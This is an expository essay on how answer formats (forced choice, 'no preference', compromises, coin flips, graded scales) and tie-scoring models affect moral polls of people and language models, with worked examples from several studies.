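If a is 0.5 for the US and Japan's b is 1.15 higher, N is e^2.3, or about 10. If the difference between two scores has a spread of 1, the model will save one Japanese person rather than one American 87 per cent of the time. N is also about 10 if a is 0.1 and the gap in b is only 0.23, but the model will then save the Japanese person only 59 per cent of the time. It will also choose ten Americans over one American only 59 per cent of the time. A rate of ten means that nationality affects the answers about as much as a tenfold difference in the number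 of lives, but both effects may be small.

The blogger Arctotherium used a similar method in *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*. An introduction to the post gives the paper's ranking of lives by nationality for GPT-4o. Nigerian lives came first, at roughly 20 times the value of American ones, followed by Pakistani, Indian, Brazilian, Chinese, Japanese, Italian, French, German, British and finally American lives.

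These answers weren't random. A later version of *Utility Engineering* compared GPT-4o with a simulated respondent that picked "A" or "B" at random. Scores fitted to the choices on some pairs correctly predicted 92 per cent of GPT-4o's choices on other pairs, but only 50 per cent of the simulated respondent's.

The researchers also treated decisive answers as a sign that a model has a preference about most pairs. On average, GPT-4o gave its more common answer 90 per cent of the time. The simulated respondent scored 59 per cent rather than 50, because 20 coin tosses seldom split evenly. But when "A" and "B" are the only answers, a consistent tie-break looks just as predictable and decisive as a preference.

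### Adding "no preference"

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) suspected that the ranking of countries depended on the lack of a neutral answer. They asked GPT-4o about every pair of the same 11 countries, in both orders and three times each. Option A was to save a person from one country, and option B was to save a person from the other. One version of the question offered four answers, from "strongly prefer Option A" to "strongly prefer Option B". The other version added "no preference" in the middle. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1 and averaged them for each country.

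GPT-4o favoured some countries over others on the four-point scale, but on the five-point scale it chose "no preference" in every comparison, so all 11 countries scored 0.5.

This is an even more extreme case than the choice between men and women in Bigman and Gray's study of driverless cars. In the formula x + qn, x is now zero and n is 100 per cent, so the ranking on the four-point scale came entirely from q, which is how the model leans when it can't be neutral. The researchers used both orders, so the names of the countries probably affected the answers, but only when GPT-4o had to favour one of them.

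Khan and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o "consistently indicates equal valuation of human lives regardless of nationality" when it can answer neutrally. This fits their data, but they didn't recalculate the exchange rates. They compared one life with one life, which can reveal a gap in b but gives no information about a. Suppose we asked GPT-4o to choose between saving ten Americans and one Nigerian, with "no preference" still on offer. A model that valued all lives equally should strongly prefer to save the ten. If GPT-4o answered "no preference" again, either it was avoiding the comparison or it valued one Nigerian as much as ten Americans. The experiment didn't include questions like this, so we don't know how GPT-4o would have answered.

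Replacing "A or B" with a scale also makes this an imperfect repeat of the original experiment, although the four-point version did produce a ranking of countries. The repeat tested only one model, which is now well out of date.

Mantas Mazeika, first author of *Utility Engineering*, said in the online discussion of the paper that the exchange rates also moved much closer to 1 when models reasoned before answering. He suggested that the quick and reasoned answers could be seen as two sets of values, like a person's snap reactions and considered views. If so, a table of exchange rates describes a model's quick answers to a particular question, and it would be a mistake to use it to predict what the model would do after thinking about a real case.

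A neutral answer doesn't always have such a large effect, and models don't choose one just because it is offered. In another experiment, Khan and colleagues had models rate job applicants' cover letters, which GPT-4o had rewritten to sound, for example, more individualist or more collectivist. The models used four-, five- and six-point scales, and only the five-point scale had a neutral answer. Average ratings varied little across the three scales, with a standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. When models compared two letters directly and could answer "no preference", their ratings were generally more spread out than when they rated one letter at a time.

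### Values in general and values in particular cases

If a model has a ranking of values, it should show the same ranking when asked about the values in general and when deciding particular cases. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested how closely the two rankings agree in 24 models, and how much that agreement depends on which answers the models are allowed to give.

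They used 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy, justice and creativity. They got each model's stated ranking by asking it to compare the values in pairs, without describing a situation. They got its ranking in practice by giving it 3,000 dilemmas in which the two possible actions served different values, and scoring each value by how often the model chose the action that served it. They ran both parts with two answers, and again with two more, "equal preference" and "depends". GPT-4o-mini sorted the replies into these categories.

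When the models could give a neutral answer to questions about values in general, they did so between 48.2 and 100 per cent of the time. This isn't surprising, since "Is truthfulness more important than privacy?" is hard to answer without knowing what the truth is about and who wants to hide it. The dilemmas include those details, and the models differed much more on them. The Llama models mostly still chose one of the two actions. Some versions of an 8-billion-parameter model from Mistral gave a neutral answer to nearly every dilemma. Google's small Gemma 3 4B answered "equal preference" about 70 per cent of the time.

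Mahajan and colleagues left neutral answers out of the rankings and measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of values and d is the difference between a value's positions in the two rankings. When Llama 3.1 405B had only two answers to choose from in both parts, it scored about 0.2. When the researchers allowed neutral answers about values in general, but still made the model choose in the dilemmas, its score rose to about 0.7. With 16 values, the typical gap between a value's two positions therefore shrank from about six places to three and a half. Other models also improved markedly.

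The researchers think the correlation rose because a neutral answer removes comparisons on which the model has only a weak preference or none. In the two-answer version, these count as much as comparisons on which it has a firm view. This explanation is plausible, and it is a good argument for allowing a neutral answer. It would be more convincing if the correlation were also recalculated from the original forced answers, using only the pairs on which the model was later willing to choose. If it rose by the same amount, the improvement would have come from dropping the weak comparisons rather than from different answers to the remaining ones.

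When the researchers allowed neutral answers in both parts, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models. The rankings were now based on very few answers, so the low correlations don't show that the models' stated values have nothing to do with their choices. The researchers excluded only models that were neutral more than 99 per cent of the time, so a ranking of 16 values could rest on as few as 30 of the 3,000 dilemmas. The stated ranking has the same weakness. Sixteen values make 120 pairs, and if a model is neutral on 90 per cent of them, only 12 remain, which is too few to connect all the values. A value that appears in just one of those 12 pairs has a win rate of either 0 or 100 per cent.

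Two unrelated rankings of 16 values will often have a correlation anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5 by chance. We would therefore expect low scores like these if too little information were left to rank the values, and Mahajan and colleagues call the correlation unreliable in this case. Llama's original score of 0.2 is also hard to distinguish from no agreement, while 0.7 is clearly above that range.

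The researchers also looked at whether more capable models were more consistent. Among the 16 models that had a score on a general index of capability, the correlation between capability and agreement was −0.2 with two answers in both parts, 0.58 with neutral answers in the stated part only, and −0.04 with neutral answers in both. Only the second result was statistically significant, and a different measure of correlation gave 0.42, which was not significant. This is weak evidence, because there were few models and several tests, but it shows that changing the response format could lead someone to the opposite conclusion about whether more capable models are more consistent.

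Finally, the researchers gave each model its own stated ranking as an instruction before it judged the dilemmas. A few models then followed the ranking slightly more closely, but many followed it less, including all of Anthropic's Claude models in the study. If the ranking had described priorities the models already used, we would not expect this instruction to make them follow it less.

### Adding a compromise

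In the experiments by Choi and colleagues, the extra answers were new courses of action. The researchers began with 307 two-option dilemmas. In 156, which were based on film plots, a person faces the problem, and in the other 151 an AI system does. They then added a compromise and what they call a reframed alternative.

Suppose a nurse learns that a colleague has been stealing painkillers, and can either report her or keep quiet. A compromise would be to give the colleague until Friday to come forward and report her if she doesn't. This keeps part of what each original option protects, with a definite rule for trading one off against the other. A reframed alternative changes the problem. For example, the nurse might ask the hospital to check how every ward stores its drugs, which turns a question about loyalty into one about the hospital's procedures.

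Graduate students and people with graduate degrees wrote the added options for 164 of the dilemmas, and GPT-5 wrote them for the other 143. Five people judged each dilemma, and the answer with the most votes counted as the human choice. The researchers gave 15 models the same dilemmas in five wordings, shuffled the options, and took each model's most common answer. The table shows how often each added option won.

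| | Compromise | Reframed | Either one |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, options written by people | 34.8% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| People, options written by GPT-5 | 37.8% | 24.5% | 62.2% |
| Models, options written by people | 25.9% | 15.0% | 41.0% |
| Models, options written by GPT-5 | 52.1% | 29.9% | 82.0% |
| Random choice | 25% | 25% | 50% |

Choi and colleagues conclude that people and models often prefer a compromise to either original option. We need the last row to judge this, because two of the four options would win half the time if everyone chose at random. People chose an added option for 61 per cent of the dilemmas. Chance would not easily explain that if the dilemmas were independent, but it is only 11 points above random choice. The whole excess came from compromises, as the reframed alternatives did no better than chance. All the votes in the two-option and four-option experiments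 also came from just 31 people, most of them under 30, so a few participants who favoured compromise could have had a large influence.

Overall, the models chose the added options 60 per cent of the time, almost the same as people did. But they chose the options written by GPT-5 82 per cent of the time, and those written by people less often than they would have at random. It would therefore be wrong to conclude from the overall figures that models and people like added options equally.

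The researchers warn that the two sets of options were for different dilemmas, so the gap doesn't prove that the writer caused it. GPT-5 may have been given dilemmas with more obvious compromises, but that probably isn't the main reason for the gap, because people judged the same dilemmas and their rate rose by only 1.9 points.

GPT-5's options may simply have been better. In a separate test, people compared added options written for the same dilemmas by humans and by three models. GPT-5's compromises won 58 per cent of their comparisons overall, and those written by humans won 29 per cent. But quality doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because people in the main experiment were hardly more likely to choose GPT-5's options.

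Style may explain part of the gap. GPT-5 had written or expanded the two original options in every dilemma, so when people wrote the added options, only those were in a different style. A model that favours model-written prose would tend to pick an original option, which would help to explain why the rate was below 50 per cent. Style can't explain why the rate was so far above 50 per cent when GPT-5 had helped write all four options. GPT-5's own gap of 45 points was similar to the average for the other models, so the gap isn't due to GPT-5 favouring its own work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the smallest gap, at 14 points.

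The instructions also influenced the models' choices. The main prompt told them to consider whether each option was ethical, feasible and helpful in resolving the conflict, and a compromise has an advantage on the last point. The researchers tried a neutral prompt on 12 of the models, and all 12 chose the added options less often. Their average rate fell from 58 to 49 per cent, which is almost exactly what random choice would give. GPT-5's rate fell from 66 to 62 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 66 to 53. The people had simply picked the response they thought most appropriate, so the neutral prompt probably gives the fairer comparison. It suggests that the models were less drawn to the added options than people were.

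The researchers also report that models agree with people more about the added options than about the original ones, but this apparent difference comes from how often the models chose the added options. In the film-based dilemmas, when people chose an added option, the models also chose an added option 69 per cent of the time on average. When people chose an original option, the models also chose an original option only 50 per cent of the time. The models chose added options in about 60 per cent of these dilemmas overall, so if their choices had been unrelated to people's, they would have agreed with people about 60 per cent of the time on the added options and 40 per cent on the original ones. Agreement was therefore 8 points better than chance on the added options and 10 points better on the original ones.

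To see whether the new options changed which values people and models favoured, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 label every option with up to three of 16 values. They then compared the labels on the chosen options in the two-option and four-option versions:

| Change in a value's share of the labels | People | Seven models |
|---|---|---|
| Wisdom, film-based dilemmas | +5.8 points | +5.2 to +8.6 |
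| Freedom, film-based dilemmas | −0.8 | −7.5 to −4.4 |
| Wisdom, AI dilemmas | +1.2 | +2.2 to +5.4 |
| Freedom, AI dilemmas | +4.5 | −0.3 to +2.4 |

The rise in wisdom may be due more to the labels than to a change in anyone's values. The definition of wisdom included sound judgement and careful thought about consequences, which would fit almost any sensible compromise. Someone who cared about honesty as much as before, but could now choose an option that was both honest and kind, would also appear to have moved towards wisdom. The figures for freedom are more interesting, because people and models had the same options with the same labels. In the film-based dilemmas, the models moved away from options that protected someone's freedom to choose, while people hardly did.

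The human data can't show whether the added options changed which original option people preferred, as the chance to sacrifice oneself did in the trolley problem. Different people answered the two versions, with only five votes on each dilemma, and many of the votes in the four-option version went to the added options. For many dilemmas, only two or three votes would be left to compare the original pair.

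### A coin that models rarely flip

Most of the eight models tested in *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) almost never chose to flip a coin, whereas the models in the studies so far often took a neutral answer or a compromise when they could. The kidney dilemmas came from the study by McElfresh's team, in which people chose the coin 30 per cent of the time. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more often than the other seven models, but still much less often than people did.

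A model might avoid choosing a coin flip because it seems a callous way to decide who gets a kidney, so the researchers replaced that option with others, such as "Both patients deserve the kidney", "Both patients are too similar" and "I need more information". The new wordings had some effect on Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but neutral answers remained rare.

The models' answers were also much more uniform than people's when only two answers were offered. People chose the less popular patient in a pair about 17 per cent of the time, while the models did so between 0.2 and 6.3 per cent of the time, depending on the model.

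Another experiment in the paper suggests a reason. The researchers described eight kinds of patient, each young or old, a rare or frequent drinker, and otherwise healthy or in remission from skin cancer, and asked about all 28 pairs. Two DeepSeek models always favoured the younger patient, whatever the other details. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.0 Flash always favoured the lighter drinker. A respondent who decides by one detail, and looks at the next only to break a tie, will have an answer whenever the patients differ in any way. People were more inclined to weigh the details against each other. Most favoured younger patients, but might still choose an older one if the younger one drank heavily and had been seriously ill. Someone who weighs details this way will sometimes find them nearly balanced, and may then want to flip a coin.

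### A middle answer that models always took

Andric (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, had the reverse problem when he tried to measure how altruistic language models are. In a pilot study, he offered the models a selfish option, an altruistic one and a balanced one, and every model chose the balanced option every time.

Andric regarded this as hedging and redesigned the test to prevent it. He removed the middle option, told the models they were advising a friend, and accepted only "A" or "B". One question was whether a friend with $100 should keep it all or donate it all. The 24 models in the main study chose the altruistic option 65.6 per cent of the time on average, with individual models ranging from 48 to 85 per cent. He concluded that forced choices "reveal true preferences hidden by hedging".

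The new test separates the models better, since a question that every model answers the same way can't separate them. But that doesn't mean the balanced answers were hiding something. Keeping some of the $100 and giving some away is a good answer, and plenty of people would consider it better than either extreme. In another of the new questions, a friend can take all of $10 or split it equally with someone else, and the equal split counts as the altruistic answer. In a test with three options, the same split might well have been the balanced answer.

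Khan's team and Andric drew opposite conclusions from almost the same pattern. In both studies, the models always chose the middle answer when it was available and showed clear differences when it wasn't. Khan's team trusted the middle answer and attributed the differences to the method. Andric thought the models used the middle answer to avoid choosing, and trusted the differences instead. The pattern fits both readings, so choosing between them requires other evidence.

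### Judgement or trained habit

The polls differed in what a middle answer meant and in how often models gave it:

| Study | What the model compared | Middle answer | How often models chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | One life in each of two countries | No preference | Always (GPT-4o) |
| Andric's pilot | Helping oneself or others | A balanced action | Always |
| Mahajan and colleagues | Two values in general | Equal, or depends | 48 to 100% |
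| Mahajan and colleagues | Two actions in a dilemma | Equal, or depends | From seldom to nearly always |
| Choi and colleagues | Two actions in a dilemma | A compromise | 26 or 52%, depending on the writer |
| Dickerson and colleagues | Two kidney patients | A coin flip, among others | Rarely |

Differences between models can't explain all of this, because GPT-4o took part in both the first study and the last. It was neutral every time between people from different countries, but it almost never chose to flip a coin between kidney patients. The most obvious difference is what the questions said about the people. Khan's team mentioned only their nationality, which most of us think should make no difference to whether someone is saved. The kidney patients differed in age, drinking and dependants, and people disagree about whether those should count. GPT-4o therefore seems to have responded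 to what each question was about, which counts against the idea that it picks a middle answer whenever one is offered.

This doesn't necessarily mean it weighed the cases. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and raters would probably object to a chatbot that ranked human lives by nationality. A model could learn to say "no preference" whenever a question mentions nationality, without changing its other choices. Andric suspected that this kind of training causes hedging, but his pilot didn't test the idea. A direct test would be to ask a model the same questions before and after the training.

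People also learn as children that they shouldn't value foreigners less, and we don't usually call their belief in equality just a habit because of that. It matters more whether the neutral answer changes when the case does, which we can't tell from an answer that a model gives 100 per cent of the time. If GPT-4o had said "no preference" between one life and one life, but had chosen ten lives over one whatever the countries, we would have good evidence that it treats lives as equal. If it had said "no preference" in both cases, the answer would look much more like a reflex.

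By this standard, some of the models in the study by Mahajan and colleagues seem to have been following a habit. The Mistral models that were neutral on nearly all of 3,000 dilemmas can't have found almost every one evenly balanced, unless the dilemmas were remarkably well matched. The Llama models chose an action in most of the same cases. The kidney results may show the opposite habit, of always picking somebody. Neither a neutral answer nor a lack of coin flips shows how difficult the models found a choice.

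Further training can change how often a model gives the neutral answer. Dickerson's team trained four open models on a small number of people's decisions about who should get a kidney, including decisions to flip a coin. The models then gave the neutral answer more often, which brought their overall rate closer to people's. But they mostly gave it for pairs of patients where people had not, so they had not learned which choices people find hard.

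## Choosing the answers to offer and scoring them

A moral poll can use at least seven response formats. The table compares them for questions about which of two acts is morally worse.

| Format | What it can show | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two answers | Which act people pick when they have to pick one | One quick question per pair | Guesses count as much as firm views |
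| Two answers and "equally bad" | How many people see no difference | More respondents, since some take no side | People who can't compare the acts have no accurate answer |
| Separate "equally bad", "it depends" and "I reject the question" | Why people take no side | Longer instructions and small numbers in each group | Respondents may not draw the same distinctions as the designer |
| Graded comparison, from "much worse" to "much less bad" | How strong each view is | Slightly more thought per pair | One person's "much worse" is another's "slightly worse" |
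| Separate ratings | Whether an act is wrong at all | One question per scenario instead of one per pair | People use the scale differently and see nothing to compare the act with |
| Worst and least bad of four or more | Several pairs at once | More reading per question | The other scenarios on the list may influence the choice |
| Free text | What the answer depends on, and answers the designer missed | Somebody has to sort the replies | The sorting can lose what the replies contained |

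Two answers are enough for a poll about what people would do when they have to act, but in a poll about what they think, the separate neutral answers are usually worth the extra length. Mahajan and colleagues found that the small model Qwen-3-8B mostly answered "depends" when comparing values in general, while Gemma 3 4B mostly answered "equal preference" in the dilemmas. With a single neutral answer, these responses would have looked the same.

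A designer can also get both kinds of result from the same people by offering the neutral answers first, then asking anyone who chose one which act they would pick if they had to. The follow-up question measures which way the neutral group leans, so the designer doesn't have to guess it from the forced vote.

Graded comparisons have long been used outside ethics. Agresti (1992), in *Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data*, analysed an experiment in which 30 secretaries compared five brands of typewriter ribbon, using seven answers from a strong preference for one brand to a strong preference for the other. In one of his models, if a mild preference for ribbon 3 over ribbon 4 is λ times as likely as the reverse, a moderate one is λ² times as likely and a strong one λ³ times. The estimates were 3.4, 11.5 and 38.9. The grades added this information about strength, but counting every preference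 as one win and every "no preference" as half a win gives the same ranking of the five ribbons.

With a best-worst question, respondents see four or more scenarios and name the worst and the least bad. If someone shown A, B, C and D says that A is the worst and D the least bad, we know their view on every pair except B and C. An answer about n scenarios reveals the respondent's view on 2n − 3 pairs, which is five of six for a list of four but only 17 of 45 for a list of ten. A poll could cover the 1,225 pairs in a set of 50 scenarios with as few as 245 questions about four scenarios each. But a single answer can never contain a cycle, so researchers can look for cycles only by comparing answers to different lists.

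Free text can show what a neutral answer means, if the researcher keeps that information. In *Evaluating Moral Beliefs across LLMs through a Pluralistic Framework*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) asked language models in Chinese whether various kinds of behaviour were moral. When asked about loud shouting, ChatGPT replied that it depended: shouting to express a feeling could be fine if it disturbed nobody, but shouting to intimidate someone was not. The researchers classified the word as neutral and filtered it out, although ChatGPT had given a clear verdict on each kind of shouting.

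### Why ratings and comparisons can disagree

Similar groups of people can rank the same two items in opposite orders depending on whether they rate the items separately or compare them side by side. Hsee (1996), in *The evaluability hypothesis*, asked students to imagine shopping for a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw only one dictionary offered more for the one that looked new, about $24 against $20. Students who saw both offered more for the one with the torn cover, about $27 against $19.

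Hsee's explanation was that some features are easier than others to judge on their own. Anyone can tell that a torn cover is a defect, but few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot until they see a dictionary with 20,000. A 1999 review by Hsee, Blount, Loewenstein and Max Bazerman described similar reversals in many studies.

Some features of a wrong are also hard to judge without a comparison. Suppose one landlord overcharges 300 tenants by £50 each and swears at a tenant who complains. Another overcharges 900 tenants by the same amount and is polite to them all. A respondent who rates only one landlord has little idea whether 300 or 900 tenants is a lot, but knows that swearing at a tenant is rude, so the first landlord might get the worse rating. A respondent who compares the two can easily see that the second landlord overcharged 600 more tenants.

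Experiments in *Principled moral sentiment and the flexibility of moral judgment and decision making* (Bartels, 2008) found differences of this kind in moral judgement. People judged policies that either deliberately damaged a resource to prevent greater damage or let the greater damage happen. When they saw one decision at a time, their approval of doing harm depended partly on whether they endorsed moral rules. When they saw both decisions together, their approval depended on the total harm, not on whether the policy did the harm or allowed it.

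Barak-Corren, Tsay and colleagues (2016) did something similar with two versions of the trolley problem. Most people who see the versions separately approve of diverting the trolley but not of pushing the man off the bridge. People who considered them together were more likely to judge the two actions alike, either approving of both because they saved more lives or rejecting both. In their later experiments, people who had to choose between two harmful actions preferred the one that saved more lives, even though it was more aversive.

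Bazerman, Gino and colleagues (2011), in *Joint evaluation as a real-world tool for managing emotional assessments of morality*, recommend evaluating options together to keep emotional reactions in check. Kaplan objected that this falsely contrasted an emotional self with a reasoning one. Bazerman and colleagues replied in *The power of the cognition-emotion distinction for morality* that people use both emotion and reasoning whether they see options together or separately, and that they had claimed only that people rely more on emotion when they see them separately.

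Comparing two scenarios isn't necessarily more accurate than rating each one separately. Putting them side by side draws attention to their differences, which the respondent may normally consider unimportant. People usually hear about one wrong at a time, so separate ratings may better predict how they will react to a news story, while comparisons are more relevant to someone choosing between two policies. If the two methods give different results, that doesn't necessarily mean either one contains a mistake.

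### When ties decide the ranking

Once a poll allows "equally bad", someone has to decide how to count it, and that decision can reverse the ranking. Suppose that 100 people compare scenario U with scenario W, and another 100 compare V with W:

| | Worse than W | Less bad than W | Equally bad | Score if ties are dropped | Score if a tie is half a win |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 12 | 3 | 85 | 80% | 54.5% |
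| V | 60 | 30 | 10 | 66.7% | 65% |

If we drop the ties, U wins 12 of 15 comparisons and ranks above V, which wins 60 of 90. If we count each tie as half a win, U scores 12 + 42.5 = 54.5 and V scores 60 + 5 = 65, so V ranks higher.

Counting a tie as half a win assumes that neutral respondents would have split evenly if forced to choose, while dropping ties assumes that they would have split in the same proportion as everyone else. In the kidney experiment by McElfresh and colleagues, the actual split seems to have been between the two. Among people who chose a patient, 89 per cent chose the more popular one, but only about 71 per cent of those who flipped a coin would have done so if forced to choose.

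The two rules also differ in how much data they use. Without the ties, U's 80 per cent comes from only 15 people, so its lead of 13.3 points over V is 1.2 standard errors. If ties count as half a win, V leads by 10.5 points, or about 2.2 standard errors. The 85 people who called U and W equally bad expressed a view about U, so counting that answer as half a win seems the better default. But if the order changes with the rule, the researcher should publish both versions.

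A poll can also remove ties by asking again. *Drawn Games and Tied Pools* (2025) describes showing a judge the same two items repeatedly until the judge picks one, which might suit a test of first impressions. In a moral poll, this still forces a choice, and it would hide how many people were undecided at first.

### Two models that allow ties

The Davidson model (1970) adds a third outcome to Bradley-Terry. If scenarios i and j have strengths π(i) and π(j), the three probabilities are

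p(i is worse) = π(i)/D

p(j is worse) = π(j)/D

p(tie) = δ√(π(i)π(j))/D

where D = π(i) + π(j) + δ√(π(i)π(j)), so that they add up to 1. The parameter δ controls how common ties are. Suppose i gets 45 votes, j gets 15 and 40 people call them equally bad. The ratio of the strengths is then 45/15 = 3, and δ is 40/√(45 × 15), or about 1.54. We can check this by setting π(i) to 3 and π(j) to 1. The tie term is 1.54 × √3 = 2.67 and D is 6.67, which gives back 45, 15 and 40 per cent.

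*Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (Firth, Kosmidis and Turner, 2019) lists some useful properties of the model. Ties are most likely between scenarios of equal strength, where their probability is δ/(2 + δ), or 44 per cent in this example. When every pair gets the same number of votes, the model ranks scenarios in the same order as counting wins plus half the ties, whatever the value of δ. The paper also extends the model to questions with three or more items, so a poll that asks for the worst of four scenarios can let people name two as tied for worst.

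The Rao-Kupper model (1967) treats a tie as a difference too small to notice. It has a parameter θ, which is at least 1:

p(i is worse) = π(i)/(π(i) + θπ(j))

p(j is worse) = π(j)/(π(j) + θπ(i))

p(tie) = (θ² − 1)π(i)π(j)/[(π(i) + θπ(j))(π(j) + θπ(i))]

When θ is 1, the Rao-Kupper model allows no ties and reduces to Bradley-Terry. A respondent calls one act worse only if it seems worse by more than the logarithm of θ, a threshold that *A Bayesian Look at the Rao-Kupper Model for Paired Comparisons* (2013) interprets as the judge's inability to tell two items apart. *The Rao-Kupper Model* (2023), an online explanation of the method, notes that Davidson's formula for ties is simpler.

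For the same votes of 45, 15 and 40, θ is about 2.63 and the ratio of the strengths is about 2.15, compared with 3 in the Davidson model. Both models reproduce the votes exactly, so neither ratio is more correct, but strengths from one model shouldn't be compared with those from the other.

Neither model solves the problem of U and V. If we fit the Davidson model to both pairs with a single δ, V ranks higher, at 3.4 times the strength of W, compared with 1.4 times for U. But the fitted model predicts ties in about 50 per cent of the answers about U and 45 per cent of those about V, when the actual figures are 85 and 10 per cent. If we give each pair its own δ, the model fits perfectly, but U ranks higher, at 4 times the strength of W, compared with twice for V.

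Real tie rates also vary in ways that a single parameter can't explain. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, analysed a survey in which 303 students in Vienna compared foreign universities in pairs and said which they would rather attend. She used a bell-curve version of the Rao-Kupper model. It gave Milan almost the same score as both Barcelona and St. Gallen, and implies that about 12 per cent of students would have no preference in each comparison. But 22 per cent had no preference between Milan and Barcelona, and only 9 per cent had none between Milan and St. Gallen. Perhaps students found Milan more like Barcelona than like St. Gallen.

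Cattelan got the same ranking of the six universities whether she used this model or counted ties as half a win, but she warns that results can differ when there are many ties. Researchers should therefore compare the predicted and actual tie rates for each pair before trusting either model.

### Why "it depends" is not a tie

In both models, a tie is evidence that two scenarios are close together, but an answer of "it depends" is not. Someone who can't judge the broken promise without knowing why the woman stayed away may think it much worse than the theft if she had one reason and much less bad if she had another.

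Suppose that 10 of the 40 neutral answers in the last example were "equally bad" and 30 were "it depends". Scoring all 40 as ties gives i a score of 65 per cent. Scoring only the 10 as ties and leaving out the other 30 gives 50 out of 70, or 71 per cent, and reduces δ from 1.54 to 0.38. If δ applies to the whole poll, a value of 1.54 would also make the model predict more ties between scenarios that nobody had said "it depends" about.

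Leaving these people out also affects the result, because the score then describes only the other 70. The researcher can show how much this matters by calculating the highest and lowest possible scores. The score for i would be 80 per cent if all 30 chose i after learning more, and 50 per cent if they all chose j. If a missing fact kept them from choosing, asking again with fuller scenarios is better. The researcher should also avoid counting rejections of the question as ties.

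### Two earlier conversions

Researchers have sometimes converted one answer format into another in ways that discarded much of the information. Ji, Chen and colleagues' *MoralBench* (2024), a test for language models, adapted the Moral Foundations Vignettes and a moral questionnaire that people answer on a scale from 0 to 5. The models could only answer "agree" or "disagree". If the average human score for a statement was H, a model got H points for agreeing and 5 − H for disagreeing. For a statement with an average of 2.73, a model got 2.73 points for agreeing and 2.27 for disagreeing.

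This format doesn't record how strongly a model agrees or whether it would have chosen the middle of the scale. The scoring also discards the spread of human opinion, because an average near 2.5 could mean that most people chose answers near the middle or that half chose 0 and half chose 5. In either case, a model gets almost the same points for both answers.

Ji and colleagues also showed models two statements and asked which was more moral, counting the one with the higher human score as correct. But people had scored the statements one at a time, and people's judgements can change when they compare statements instead, so a model could lose points for differing from the ratings in the same way people do. For the vignettes, the original panel had rated how wrong each act was, so a higher score should mean a less moral act. Ji and colleagues don't explain in the main text whether they reversed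 these scores.

Of five models given the questionnaire, Meta's LLaMA-2 had the highest total score when asked to agree or disagree with statements, but the lowest when asked to choose between them. The researchers took such inconsistencies as a sign that models lacked a deep understanding of the statements. That may be true, but the change of format and the doubtful answer key could also have contributed to the inconsistencies.

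Liu and colleagues used forced choices between two options to rank moral principles. They generated dilemmas with ChatGPT and Ernie Bot, a Chinese chatbot, and kept 472 after screening them by hand. Each option corresponded to one or two of 184 principles, such as honesty or family. Four models and 30 Chinese university students chose an option and rated how firm their choice was from 1 to 3. The researchers converted each choice into statements that one principle outranked another. They cite best-worst scaling as their method, but respondents chose between two options rather than picking the best and worst from a longer list.

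They then dropped every choice with a firmness of 1, and every choice that changed when the options swapped places. If two principles had beaten each other in different dilemmas, they kept only the winner and the size of its lead. A result of 55 to 45 became 10 to 0, the same as if the principle had won all of just ten comparisons. This hides disagreement and can make a ranking look much more decisive than the choices were. Many pairs of principles were also never compared. The 184 principles make 16,836 pairs, but each dilemma supplied at most four, or 1,888 in all.

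The exclusions affected some models far more than others. Only ChatGLM gave any choices a firmness of 1, and it did so 43 per cent of the time. After the exclusions, its ranking of principles was the closest to the students', even though ChatGPT and Gemini had agreed with the students more often on the dilemmas themselves. The researchers suggest that the exclusions may explain this mismatch. If so, which model most resembled the students depended on which choices the researchers excluded.

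### Testing the effect of the format

A researcher can measure the effect of a format by running two versions of the same poll, with the same scenarios, wording and balance of orders, and randomly assigning each respondent, or each run of a language model, to one version. If one format ran in March and the other in June, the researcher could not separate the effect of the format from changes in the respondents or the model.

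The table uses the same two-answer votes as before from the invented poll about stealing from a charity tin, leaving a shared flat without paying the rent, reading a sister's diary and pushing into a queue. It also shows votes from another 100 people per pair, who were allowed to answer "equally bad" as well.

| Pair | Votes with two answers | Votes with three answers | Equally bad |
|---|---|---|---|
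| Tin, rent | 65 to 35 | 45 to 20 | 35% |
| Tin, diary | 70 to 30 | 48 to 22 | 30% |
| Tin, queue | 90 to 10 | 85 to 7 | 8% |
| Rent, diary | 55 to 45 | 12 to 28 | 60% |
| Rent, queue | 80 to 20 | 70 to 14 | 16% |
| Diary, queue | 75 to 25 | 68 to 15 | 17% |

The report should give the neutral rate for each pair, as in the last column, because the overall rate of 28 per cent would hide that most people saw no difference between the rent and the diary.

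Next, the researcher scores both versions and compares the rankings. With two answers, the scores are still 75 per cent for the tin, 56.7 for the rent, 50 for the diary and 18.3 for the queue. With three answers, and each tie counted as half a win, they are 71.5 for the tin, 52.5 for the rent, 57.2 for the diary and 18.8 for the queue. The rent ranks above the diary with two answers but below it with three, whether ties are counted as half a win or dropped.

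In the two-answer version, the rent leads the diary by 20 votes, with a 95 per cent interval from −6 to 46. In the three-answer version, it trails by 14, with an interval from −33 to 5. Both intervals include zero, so neither version alone can reliably order the two scenarios. The gap changed by 34 votes between versions, with a standard error of 16.5 and an interval from about 2 to 66, which is some evidence that the format affected it.

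That is 2.06 standard errors, just past the usual threshold of 1.96. But the researcher picked this pair after looking at all six, and the stricter threshold for six pairs is 2.64. The report should name the rent and the diary as the pair that changed places, and describe the change as likely but unconfirmed. If the true percentages are those in the table, a repeat would need about 285 votes per pair in each format to have an 80% chance of passing the stricter threshold.
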